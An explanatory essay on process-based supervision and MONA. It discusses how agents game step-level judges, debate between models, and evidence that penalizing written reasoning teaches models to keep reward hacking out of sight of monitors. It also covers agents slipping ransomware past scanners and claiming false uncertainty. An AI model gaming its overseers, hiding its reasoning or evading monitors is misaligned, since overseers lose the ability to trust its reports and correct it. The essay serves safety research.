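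How easily a model can game the judge also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. Suppose a process reward model looks only for mathematical errors. It might give 0.99 to a line that restates the problem, which is certainly correct, and 0.7 to a line that attempts the hard part, which may be wrong. Training on each step's own score would then teach the model to stall. Ordinary reinforcement learning that adds up the scores would also reward padding, because ten more restatements would add 9.9 to the total. MONA avoids this particular problem by basing approval on how useful a step will be, but usefulness is harder to judge than correctness. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave gaming as one of its reasons for dropping process reward models.

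Developers can keep correcting the judge. Caleb Biddulph, who designed and ran the MONA paper's grid-game experiments, suggested continuing to train the reward model during the run and letting it reason in writing before it gives a score. In the simple picture above, if corrections lowered the flawed step's score to 0.5, the step would become rarer faster than it had spread. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and a rise in score from 0.9 to 1.0 may look like progress.

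### The restaurant and the wrong link

A reader named Daniel raised this problem in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post. He imagined training an agent to operate a computer, with one model arguing for each small action, another arguing against it and a third acting as judge. He asked whether this training run wouldn't "basically hack the judges" and produce actions that look good to them but don't accomplish anything in the real world.

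Shah replied that his answer would depend a lot on the kind of failure Daniel meant. Daniel seemed to be describing a fairly weak agent, and Shah didn't see why it would hack the judge. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu." The agent should then go back and click on "Book." The overseer can see what has happened so far and shouldn't immediately repeat the mistake. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, though he took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. He thought an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, would be enough for a weak agent, without any debate.

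This answer is convincing for lapses of attention, which the overseer can correct at the next step, but less so for an error that the judge makes every time. If a model used as the judge consistently overrates pages full of relevant-looking information, the agent may learn to keep opening menus, and the judge's scores will not discourage this.

Another commenter, adding to Shah's reply, considered agents at or slightly above human level. The commenter thought that agents that are not yet superhuman and write less than a million tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) would find it hard enough to fool a human helped by AI debaters. With people still involved, the agent at least wouldn't learn to produce obvious gibberish. A cleverer agent or a longer chain of reasoning might eventually confuse the human so badly that the feedback was unrelated to real success. The commenter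 still thought that people's approval of the result of a weeks-long task was clearly easier to hack than their approval of one step.

That comparison seems right when people judge both, but it applies less well to tasks with a reliable final test. For example, a program that must work on thousands of hidden inputs is harder to fake than a paragraph explaining why the program will work.

### When the judge knows less than the agent

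Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step gaming is milder, partly because a single action gives the agent fewer options. In a footnote, they make the more careful claim that several steps tend to be harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens between steps and its plan can branch.

This advantage remains even if the overseer becomes far less capable than the agent, because the agent still can't watch her reaction and adjust the same proposal. But training adjusts the model based on her scores across many proposals, so the model can learn her weaknesses without reacting to her within a step. A single step can also be long enough to contain a flaw that a less capable judge would miss. In the programming experiment, one response could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

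The agent may also do less damage in one step, because designers choose how large a step is. This works if they know what the agent could accomplish in a step of that size. A step's length is a poor guide to its effects, since a command that deletes a company's database can fit on one line. Designers can forbid the agent from permanently deleting files, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent can usually cause the same result in many ways. They conclude that safe limits are hard to define outside well-understood settings. They also say that keeping steps short enough may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how short those steps would have to be.

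They also argue that single-step gaming more often produces useless behavior than dangerous behavior, because training rewards the agent for impressing the judge, and most ways to do that don't involve seizing power. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes accepts a similar argument but worries that an agent might apply what it learns about manipulating auditors to other kinds of manipulation.

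This argument holds up better than the other two as the gap in ability grows, because a confused judge doesn't especially favor dangerous steps. But she may still favor them for ordinary reasons. A plan that omits a slow safety check looks faster and cheaper, and a judge who doesn't understand what the check was for will consistently score that plan higher. Even useless work can be dangerous when people rely on it. For example, a company could run a dangerous machine because it trusted an empty safety review that looked thorough.

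One way to test whether an agent is fooling its judge is to have the judge do the task alone and compare the results. A commenter on the MONA post described three possible outcomes. The agent might learn to choose whatever the judge would have chosen. It might choose actions that seem impressive but are useless, in which case the judge would do better alone. Or it might find clever, useful actions that the judge would never have thought of.

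A member of the MONA team answered that performance on the true objective rose during training in both language-model experiments, which looked like the last possibility. The rise is encouraging, but the judges had advantages that a future overseer may lack. In the programming task, only the agent was instructed to be a bad programmer, so the rater was effectively the stronger programmer. Some of the reward came from running the code or from checking whether a loan decision was correct. The team member expected similar results from a powerful agent that developers hadn't yet tuned heavily for programming, because judging one test at a time is easy.

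Much therefore depends on whether judging remains easier than doing. Biddulph argued elsewhere that it generally is. He can tell good fiction from bad although he has little practice writing it, and he thought he would improve after a year of writing even if nobody else read his work. He contrasted this with martial arts, where people are poor at evaluating unfamiliar physical positions. An overseer should likewise be better at judging proposals that resemble work she knows than entirely new ones from a superhuman agent.

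### Smaller steps

Making steps smaller can turn single-step gaming into multi-step gaming, which MONA can handle. If the overseer judged the if-else program line by line, the model would get no reward for passing the tests until the last line. Until then, it would be rewarded for each special case only if she approved of that line, and she might well question why a sorting function needs a separate rule for the list 3, 1, 2.

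Smaller steps need more judging, however. Daniel imagined a training run with a trillion actions of about ten tokens each and 10,000 tokens of debate about each action, so the judging would use a thousand times as many tokens as the acting. With Shah's steps of a hundred actions, a debate of the same length about each step would use only ten times as many tokens as the acting, but the agent would have a hundred actions in which to hide something.

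Very small steps can also be hard to judge. A manager can often tell whether a paragraph helps a report, but not whether its fourth word does. To choose a step size that the overseer can evaluate accurately, developers need to estimate her accuracy on steps that training has selected for scoring well. She may judge those steps much less accurately than typical ones.

### A look at the immediate result

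Shah suggested showing the overseer the page that a click opened, which would catch the mistaken click on "Menu." Another commenter suggested also letting her undo the action. That would work for a web page, but not for an email that a supplier has already read.

The agent can still influence the immediate result, as GPT-OSS did in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment when it made every command report success. An overseer who saw only the success message would still be wrong, but more confident. She would need to see what the command actually did, and might need tools that the agent cannot alter.

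Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers simulated outcomes of an AI system's actions. A person who sees that flattering advice would lead to a bad purchase is less likely to reward it. But simulated outcomes can also bring back multi-step gaming, as they did in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues would rather rely on the overseer's own forecasts and use other methods against single-step gaming. They expect this to be safer for superhuman models, although it leaves the overseer without evidence that might expose a misleading proposal.

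### Two models arguing about a step

One of those other methods is debate, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe in *FindTheFlaws* as a structured dialogue between two agents that helps a judge evaluate claims. They also discuss critique, in which a model identifies possible flaws in a solution, and prover-verifier games, in which a capable model has to write solutions that a less capable one can verify.

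The commenter who considered human-level agents described a version of debate for judging individual steps:

1. A human sees a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps.
2. Two AI debaters argue about which step is better. One might point out that a line sounds insightful but only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier.
3. The human chooses a step. A leap that the human can't follow counts as worse than several clear steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct.
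4. Training teaches a judge model to imitate the human's choices, and teaches the debaters to convince the judge model.
5. The judge model's scores train the approval model that MONA uses, while humans continue to supervise the process.

Debate is useful whenever a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. It would catch the padding that a judge rewards when it looks only for errors. It would also help with the if-else program, because the critic only has to point to the special cases and the judge can check them.

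Debate is less useful when the judge can't follow the objection. One debater may correctly argue that a proposed chemical process will fail, while the other offers a simple, reassuring explanation that is false. Since training rewards both debaters for convincing the judge, it can teach them to exploit her weaknesses too. If they're copies of the agent, they might also cooperate with it instead of exposing its mistakes.

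*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a way to measure how much an independent critic adds. One model answers a programming or logic problem, and a weaker judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. In the debate condition, a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and can give reasons. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the first model defends its own answer without a critic. The researchers chose these problems because a computer can check the answers, but they ultimately care about research proposals and long projects, where they couldn't tell whether the judge's labels were right. Success on checkable problems would be good evidence that critics can help, but it wouldn't show whether they help on the tasks that most need a judge.

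### A forecaster who knows more

An overseer who can't judge a step might consult a research team, a prediction market or a stronger AI model that can. This makes it harder for the agent to win approval with an impressive proposal that won't work. But the overseer then has to trust that source, which may have aims of its own or may answer a slightly different question from the one she meant to ask.

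As in the bank-account example, traders in a prediction market could correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning the gaming behind it. Asking them to explain their forecasts would help only if the overseer could tell an honest explanation from a misleading one.

A weaker, trusted model could also learn from results which of a stronger model's ideas work. A reader proposed this in a comment on the MONA post, hoping that a more humanlike evaluator would keep the stronger model's ideas understandable. Biddulph replied that if the weaker model doesn't learn, the stronger one will come to anticipate its preferences and questions, so the arrangement is essentially MONA. If the weaker model does learn from results, he expected the stronger model eventually to suggest whatever earns the most reward, and the weaker one to do it. A small amount of such training might leave the weaker model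 guided partly by its original values and partly by long-term reward, but he saw no guarantee about what it would then do.

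## Does pressure on the steps teach a model to hide its reasoning?

Pressure on the steps can teach a model to hide its reasoning, especially when training also rewards the results those steps lead to. Many current models write down much of their thinking, so an overseer who can't tell whether a proposal is sound could read the reasoning behind it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper, reports that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage." A developer would naturally want to penalize such statements, but the penalty acts on what the model writes about its behavior, and the behavior itself may stay the same.

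### A warning from 2022

A 2022 forum comment, apparently by Christiano, anticipated the problem. The discussion was about systems that developers train mainly to work in small, human-like steps and then train "a bit" on whether they achieve the goal. The commenter expected most such systems to keep working in human-like steps and get better at it. These systems would drop strategies that didn't work for them in practice and choose more skillfully among the rest, but they wouldn't start carrying out long plans built from steps that people can't follow.

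The commenter also described three ways this could go wrong. A system that already understands a lot that people don't might start using that knowledge without any visible change in its plans. Very long training on outcomes might produce new and more frightening behavior, though it could take a very large amount of computation. Or the system might start reaching its goals in ways people dislike, and the developers might respond by correcting individual steps of its plans while still selecting for success. The commenter warned that this would probably train the system to obscure its scheme, and proposed that AI laboratories agree to treat correcting steps while selecting for success as unacceptable.

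The warning applies directly to step scores inside ordinary reinforcement learning, where the success of the whole plan counts toward the reward for every step. It applies much less to a system that gets no reward for the plan's success, because that system has no later reward to protect when a step is corrected.

### Two rewards that pull apart

Suppose a model can do a programming task honestly for a reward of 0.6, or take a shortcut that earns 1.0 without solving the problem. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

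| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than a shortcut the model mentions in its reasoning, as the developer intended. But an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most, and the model only has to leave out a few words to satisfy both rewards.

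The simple picture of training from the previous section, where each round multiplies a behavior's weight by $e^{\text{reward}}$, shows how this might develop. We assume the model initially takes the shortcut in half of its attempts and mentions it in nine out of ten of those.

| Training rounds | Attempts with a shortcut, no penalty | Share of these mentioned | Attempts with a shortcut, with penalty | Share of these mentioned |
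|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 88% | 90% | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 98% | 90% | 85% | 6% |

The model takes fewer shortcuts with the penalty than without it. But a developer who counts mentions of the shortcut would see them fall from 45% of all attempts to 24% and then to 5%, and might think the problem was nearly solved, even though by then the model is taking the shortcut 85% of the time. Without the penalty, the model takes the shortcut in almost every attempt but usually mentions it, so the developer can find the flaw in the task and fix it.

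A bigger penalty doesn't help if the monitor relies entirely on the model's admissions. Suppose instead that the monitor can also recognize a silent shortcut from the program itself, with probability $d$, and subtracts a penalty $P$ when it does. A silent shortcut then earns $1-dP$ on average, and honest work wins if

$$dP>0.4.$$

The monitor has to catch more than 80% of silent shortcuts if the penalty is 0.5, but only 20% if it is 2. However, with the larger penalty, each false alarm hurts an honest model far more. If the monitor catches no silent shortcuts ($d = 0$), no penalty is large enough.

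The model may also need to write about the shortcut in order to carry it out. If so, it will fail more often when it takes the shortcut silently. Honest work will get a higher average reward if these failures lower the average reward for a silent shortcut by more than 0.4.

Korbak and colleagues explain why a model might perform worse if it hides its reasoning. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text. For a long chain of dependent thoughts, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its written reasoning serves as working memory. They distinguish this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so, which a model can lose without losing any ability. Simple shortcuts rarely need much reasoning, so training can remove mentions of them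 with little effect on performance. A long plan to sabotage something without getting caught probably needs much more reasoning.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to do a task, a monitor may not see the part that matters. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model could write down harmless-looking reasoning that is useful for the task and leave out the incriminating part.

### What happened when developers penalized the reasoning

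The study most often cited on this question is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. It examines training that penalizes a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Other researchers have mainly concluded from it that such training can lead a model to hide the undesired reasoning while continuing the undesired behavior. Korbak and colleagues, with Baker among the senior authors, cite it for the more general claim that shaping written reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

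Google came across the same effect by accident. In October 2026 the company disclosed, in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that a penalty for gaming had mistakenly reached a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report:

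- Words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with gaming became 26% more frequent.
- The share of gaming that the model did silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in gaming, there would be 1,260 cases of gaming at the end of the run for every 1,000 at the start.

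| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases of gaming | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Cases the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Cases it did not mention | 112 | 459 |

Silent gaming would have roughly quadrupled, while gaming that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% fall therefore probably means that the model wrote less about gaming, rather than that it mentioned it less often. A developer who relied on the wording would have seen a large improvement while gaming increased.

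Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, so the penalty could not act on them directly. The frequency of words associated with gaming then stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that direct pressure caused the drop in those words when the thoughts were visible. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra gaming, because gaming often increases during reinforcement learning anyway as a model learns what gets rewarded.

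The run was small, and how readily this happens may depend on the model. Cheng points out that Gemini models, even weaker ones, have done better than OpenAI's on a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. A model with more control can presumably leave something out more easily when training rewards the omission. Even at the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its gaming, so a monitor that read the reasoning would still have been quite useful, though much less so than before.

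### The penalty with its sign reversed

In Google's run, removing the pressure kept the wording from changing. In one run of their loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally gave the penalty for mentioning an applicant's nationality the wrong sign, so they rewarded such mentions.

The result was almost the same. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention nationality in its summaries, and its decisions still depended on it. If the model had been hiding nationality to avoid a penalty, a reward should have led it to state the nationality, because doing so would have raised its score from the monitor and made the correct decision easier.

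Before this training began, Gemini 1.5 Flash already had a strong tendency not to mention nationality, which Farquhar and colleagues think explains the result. They speculate that ordinary safety training had taught it to avoid openly displaying bias in decisions such as loans. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model produces, and this model almost never mentioned nationality.

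The simple picture of training above leaves this out. In the most basic kind of reinforcement learning, if a model does something with probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more for doing it than for not doing it, the pressure toward that behavior is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\Delta.$$

For something the model does half the time, this is $0.25\Delta$. For something it does once in 1,000 attempts, it is about $0.001\Delta$, or 250 times weaker. The sign of the monitor's reward determines the sign of $\Delta$, but the sign hardly matters when $p$ is close to zero. The reward for a correct decision applied to every episode and could strengthen any helpful difference between summaries.

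This also explains why pressure had a much larger effect in Google's run. At the start, that model mentioned nearly 90% of its gaming, so the penalty often applied. In the loan task, the average penalty was already close to zero, so a model would have gained almost nothing by eliminating it.

The reversed-sign result comes from one accidental run, and the explanation about safety training is a guess. But related experiments have had similar results. The MONA team notes that Arditi and colleagues found hidden reasoning even without monitoring, in a variant of the loan task that rewarded using nationality. Other researchers have found that reasoning models often leave out things that influenced their answers, even when they aren't penalized for mentioning them.

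Avoiding training against a monitor isn't enough to ensure that a model reasons openly. Earlier training may have taught the model not to write about certain subjects, and later training may reward behavior that involves them. The MONA team gives the example of a model that first learns not to reason explicitly about deception and then undergoes reinforcement learning that rewards deception. It might become deceptive without writing about it. The team hopes that complicated schemes will still require written reasoning, but says nobody yet knows how much a reluctance to write about a subject changes this.

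The loan result is partly good news for process-based supervision, because MONA removed the incentive for concealment, which was credit passing from the later decision back to the summary.

### When training judges only the output

A developer might respond by rewarding only a model's final output, which is already how developers usually train reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues compare written reasoning under this kind of training to a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training doesn't grade either directly, but it changes both to the extent that they lead to a rewarded answer. Written reasoning can therefore contain things that the output is explicitly rewarded for not showing, such as an intention to misbehave.

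But pressure on the output can still affect the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe one way this can happen. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually produce both the reasoning and the output, so training a model to sound harmless in its answers may also make it sound harmless in its reasoning.

Credit can also get there by a more direct path, because the reasoning comes before the output and training credits it for what follows. Suppose a model mentions a shortcut in its final message half the time when it has written about the shortcut in its reasoning, but only 5% of the time when it hasn't. A monitor reads only the final message and subtracts 0.5 for a mention. Reasoning that discusses the shortcut then leads to an average penalty of

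$$0.5\times0.5=0.25,$$

while reasoning that doesn't discuss it leads to an average penalty of 0.025. Training therefore has some reason to favor silent reasoning even though the monitor never reads a word of it. The model could also learn to keep the discussion in its reasoning and leave it out of the message, which would remove the penalty just as well. Which of these it learns probably depends on how closely its outputs follow its thinking to begin with.

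Using one model to think and another to write the final message would solve the problem of shared weights. But the penalty on the message would still affect the thinking model unless the developer also kept it out of that model's training.

Human raters can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. If they can see the reasoning while rating the answers, they may prefer answers whose reasoning looks pleasant. A reward model trained on their ratings could then favor the kinds of answers that tend to follow pleasant reasoning, even if it is never given the reasoning.

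The loan task offers some support for this kind of spillover, if Farquhar and colleagues are right that ordinary safety training made the model less likely to mention nationality. Google's second run is evidence against it, since words about gaming stayed roughly constant once the penalty was no longer based on the thoughts. If the run still penalized gaming in the solutions, that pressure evidently didn't spread to the reasoning enough to change its wording much. I put more weight on Google's comparison because it changed what the penalty was based on, while the loan explanation depends on unobserved effects of earlier training. But it covers one small run and measures only words associated with gaming, so a longer run or a stronger penalty might give a different result. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an open question what kinds and amounts of pressure written reasoning can withstand.

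### Leaving written reasoning unrewarded

Google gave its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The wider industry has moved toward a similar norm. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on the safety of advanced AI, recommended in January 2026 that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" (CoT is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to avoid, where appropriate, training written reasoning for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. This is a recommendation, not evidence of what each company does.

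The main reason is that reasoning is more useful as evidence than as a training target. A developer who reads that a model is about to game its task can block the action, examine the model more closely or repair the task. If the developer instead penalizes the model for that reasoning, the reasoning becomes less reliable evidence the next time. Text that a model writes for an audience already has this weakness. Korbak and colleagues point out that when older models reason only because a user asks them to, their reasoning deserves less trust, because training pushes it to look helpful and harmless like everything else they write.

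Some seemingly milder responses have much the same effect as a penalty. For example, a developer might delete every training run in which the reasoning reveals gaming, so that none of those runs reinforces anything. But runs with unstated gaming remain in the training data and still earn full reward. Repairing the task is better because it lowers the reward for gaming whether or not the reasoning reveals it. In the example above, reducing the shortcut's reward from 1.0 to 0.3 would make honest work the best option in every case.

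However, repairs create a slower kind of pressure. If developers find flaws by reading the reasoning, they repair only the ones that appear there. Korbak and colleagues compare the effect across many training runs to evolution. After several rounds of repairs, the remaining gaming will tend to be the kind that doesn't appear in the reasoning. Making repairs still seems better than leaving known flaws in place, but developers also need a way to find flaws that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

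If customers can read a model's reasoning, its developer may also have commercial reasons to remove anything offensive, embarrassing or legally risky. The Frontier Model Forum therefore declined to recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues shared this worry but also saw that publication would let users notice and report problems, so they made no recommendation either way. Even rewarding a model for shorter reasoning may lead it to skip steps that a monitor needs to see.

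Both documents make an exception for process-based supervision. The Frontier Model Forum says future research might show it to be the right approach even if it makes written reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues say a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitoring in return for a dramatic improvement in a model's alignment. They find it plausible, "though far from clear," that some forms of the method would improve alignment substantially, and they warn that a promise to preserve written reasoning in its present form at all costs could rule those forms out. The norm is therefore a default, and how it applies in practice depends on which kind of process-based supervision a developer uses.

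### Judging thoughts and judging proposals

Scoring each line of written reasoning conflicts most directly with the norm. When a developer combines these scores with a reward for the final answer in ordinary reinforcement learning, training includes both elements described in the 2022 warning.

How much harm this does probably depends on how much the two rewards conflict. In a mathematics problem, a valid line usually helps the model reach the right answer, so it can satisfy both rewards by reasoning well. The rewards conflict when the best way to raise the final score is something the judge would penalize. Korbak and colleagues group rewards for valid steps with rewards for brevity, style and inoffensive content, because all of them put direct pressure on the reasoning. But rewarding validity encourages reasoning the model often needs anyway, while a model can avoid a penalty for expressing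 bad intentions just by changing its wording.

Ought's version is less exposed as long as each part learns only from judgments of its own job, because training then doesn't reward the network that writes search queries for adding information that helps a later network score well. That protection disappears if a developer then tunes the whole system on its final score, even if people keep correcting the individual parts. The queries might still look reasonable to the people who check them while carrying information that only the next network uses.

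Karnofsky's recipe and MONA can follow the norm, because the overseer judges a proposal rather than the hours of thinking behind it. Another forum commenter described an arrangement that takes advantage of this:

1. At each step, the model reasons privately about which proposal the overseer will approve.
2. It then presents the proposal, and only the proposal receives a score.
3. Training gives the step no credit for anything that happens later.
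4. A separate monitor reads the private reasoning, but its findings never enter the reward.

The monitor can look for the single-step gaming that MONA can't prevent. If the model writes that the overseer won't check a certain figure and then proposes a report containing that figure, the monitor can flag the report before anyone relies on it. This partly makes up for the judge knowing less than the agent, since she no longer has to find every flaw in the proposal alone.

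The monitor's findings have to stay out of the reward because penalizing a revealed intention to mislead can train the model to hide it, even within a single step. Suppose a misleading report gets an approval of 0.9 and an honest one gets 0.7. If the developer subtracts 0.3 whenever the private reasoning reveals an intention to mislead, the misleading report gets 0.6 when the reasoning reveals that intention and 0.9 when it doesn't, while the honest report still gets 0.7. Myopic training then favors misleading reports whose reasoning doesn't reveal the intention. MONA does not prevent this, because the report's approval arrives in the same step as the reasoning.

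For the same reason, spillover from the output remains, and the arrangement removes only the direct pressure. The private reasoning earns credit for the proposal it leads to, so reasoning that tends to produce less attractive proposals will become rarer. If the model also has to explain its proposal to the overseer, she scores the explanation too, so it can't be relied on as a candid account of the model's thinking.

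MONA has an advantage when concealment helps an agent get a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by operating a computer and discovers that it can profit by sending phishing emails with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Nobody anticipated this, but a basic scanner catches the ransomware in the code the agent sends. If the developer uses the scanner as a training signal for ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to get the code past the scanner, because the ransom still arrives afterward. Under MONA, the ransom doesn't add to the reward for sending the email, so the agent has no reason to look for a way past the scanner unless the overseer would approve of the email anyway.

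Another commenter in the same forum discussion argued that process-based and outcome-based supervision are each fine alone but should not be mixed. The reply added that training must also stop passing rewards back to earlier steps. Both points fit the credit argument. A pure outcome reward encourages gaming but leaves the reasoning relatively candid. Step judgments under myopic training remove the later rewards that make a long scheme worth hiding. If developers combine step judgments with those rewards, the model can still gain from a long scheme and has a reason to keep it out of the steps being judged.

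Step size complicates this division between thoughts and proposals. Smaller steps make single-step gaming easier to catch, but if a developer also splits the private reasoning into steps and judges each one, training again puts direct pressure on the reasoning. With larger steps, the reasoning can stay unrewarded, but the model has more room to work out how to fool the overseer before she sees anything. A developer who wants to use written reasoning as evidence should therefore break the actions into smaller steps, so that the overseer sees more proposals, and leave the thoughts between them unscored.

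## What capabilities would a model have to give up?

A model trained on an overseer's forecasts would have to give up good actions whose value she can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in MONA, which in return gives the agent no incentive to learn harmful plans that nobody understands. Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer training method an alignment tax. MONA gets a lower measured score than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes that score over the whole episode and MONA doesn't. But in the test-writing experiment, the MONA agent wrote better programs despite its lower score, so the loss in real performance depends on the task.

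### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game is the standard example of a good action that experts would not have approved. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google estimated from its data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move.

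Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes how the system learned. One neural network chose moves and another predicted the winner. AlphaGo first studied thousands of expert games, then played against different versions of itself and learned from the results. It also searched ahead during games. Success meant winning, so a strange-looking move that led to wins could become more likely even if every human expert disliked it.

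Suppose a strong human player had scored each move as AlphaGo proposed it, and training had used only her scores. The commentators' reaction suggests she would have scored Move 37 low. The agent might still have found the move, since MONA doesn't restrict its thinking within a step. But the move would have scored lower than an ordinary one, so training would have made the agent less likely to propose it. The agent could have tried to explain the move, but a full explanation might have had to cover a hundred moves of play and many possible replies. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA."

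A longer training horizon wouldn't necessarily help. With a horizon of ten moves, the overseer would judge the position ten moves later, but she would still have to understand the stone's purpose. Judging the move after the game would help, because experts recognized by then that it was brilliant, but MONA rules this out because it would also reward successful gaming.

Go doesn't need this protection, because its rules determine who won. In most other work, when a baffling decision is followed by an excellent score, the agent may have found something that people never discovered, or it may have reached a situation in which the score no longer measures what they want. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which has happened, or even realize that they need to ask.

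Expert judgment can also improve. Fan Hui, the European champion, had spent months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers. He found Move 37 odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. An overseer with his experience might have approved it.

### Bolts, lasers and illegible reasons

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines two companies. One chief executive insists on process-based supervision, while the other lets the team do whatever produces the most powerful AI. Byrnes assumes that process-based supervision works as intended and gives the system no unwanted goals, but he still expects the second company's system to be enormously more powerful, for three reasons.

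The first is that many good steps make sense only to someone who knows the whole project. Suppose an AI system is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't easily tell. The system aims only to propose whatever will score best, whether or not it leads to a good airplane. Byrnes therefore thinks the overseer has to be able to pick the email out of 1,000 or even 1,000,000 similar-looking proposals as the only one that advances the project, not just confirm that it is reasonable. He expects the project to go much worse than if she did the work herself, unless each audit involves redoing a large part of that work.

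Such audits may take less work than it seems, because the overseer checks only a small fraction of the steps. If she audits one step in 1,000 and has to redo 500 earlier steps to understand it, the audits add about 50% to the number of steps. They could still take far too long if she works much more slowly than the system, or if training needs a great many audits.

Byrnes's standard also fits some systems better than others. A language model has already learned from human writing what engineers usually ask suppliers, so it doesn't start by choosing at random among a million emails. If the overseer rates several emails equally, training puts no pressure on the model to change which one it prefers. A similar effect probably explains why the MONA agent kept writing varied tests even though nobody rewarded it for variety. But if the overseer slightly prefers useless emails that sound more expert,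 long training will gradually remove the model's habit of writing useful ones.

The second drawback Byrnes describes concerns steps that resolve the system's own uncertainty. In his lidar project, the system reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a type of laser pulse, and proposes buying the American safety standard for $225. The overseer can't tell whether it is really uncertain. It may already know the answer from something it read, and claim uncertainty because the proposal will score well. She can ask whether *she* would be uncertain, but the system has worked on the project longer, while she has more time to think about this step and a lifetime of experience it lacks.

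Suppose the standard costs $225 and saves $10,000 of redesign if the system doesn't know the rule, but nothing if it does. Buying it is worthwhile if there is more than a 2.25% chance that the system doesn't know. An overseer who puts the chance at 30% will approve, and the company will waste at most $225. Underestimating the chance is more expensive. If she thinks the rule is so basic that there is only a 1% chance the system doesn't know it, she will expect the purchase to save $100 and score the proposal low. Over many such cases, a system that doesn't know will learn to guess instead of asking. Outcome-based supervision could teach it when to ask, because projects would go better when it asked about things it didn't know.

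Byrnes says that a tool for reading the system's internal workings could solve this, because overseers could then reward honest reports of uncertainty. Rewarding expressions of uncertainty in the system's written reasoning would not be an adequate substitute, because training would teach the system to express uncertainty whether or not it was uncertain.

Third, the model would lose the ability to take good steps for reasons that people can't follow, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. Byrnes quotes expert Go players who said that if they had played AlphaGo's moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists." He thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. He allows that people may *want* a system that acts only for reasons they understand, though such a system would still be less capable.

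The email to the bolt supplier would be easier to judge with more context, and the laser standard would be easier to judge with reliable evidence about what the system knows. Neither addition would make the method less safe in principle, but rewarding steps that nobody can follow would weaken MONA's protection, which depends on not rewarding them.

Byrnes calls the loss of capability "potentially infinite," meaning that a system trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He holds this view strongly, more strongly than his doubts that the method helps with safety. But the view applies to future systems capable of transforming the world. He thought the AI of 2023, which wasn't very good at figuring things out or learning from its mistakes, might lose no capability or even gain some.

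Like his argument about unintended goals, this view assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as the human brain does, so it may not apply to language models. He also worries that all his complaints have good answers that he didn't try hard enough to find.

### What perfect approval would achieve

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems that bear on these complaints. Both assume that approval takes a particular form. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to earn from state $s$ onward. The overseer's approval of action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ is then the expected value of the next state if $\pi$ takes over from there:

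$$r^A(s_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s_{i+1})\right].$$

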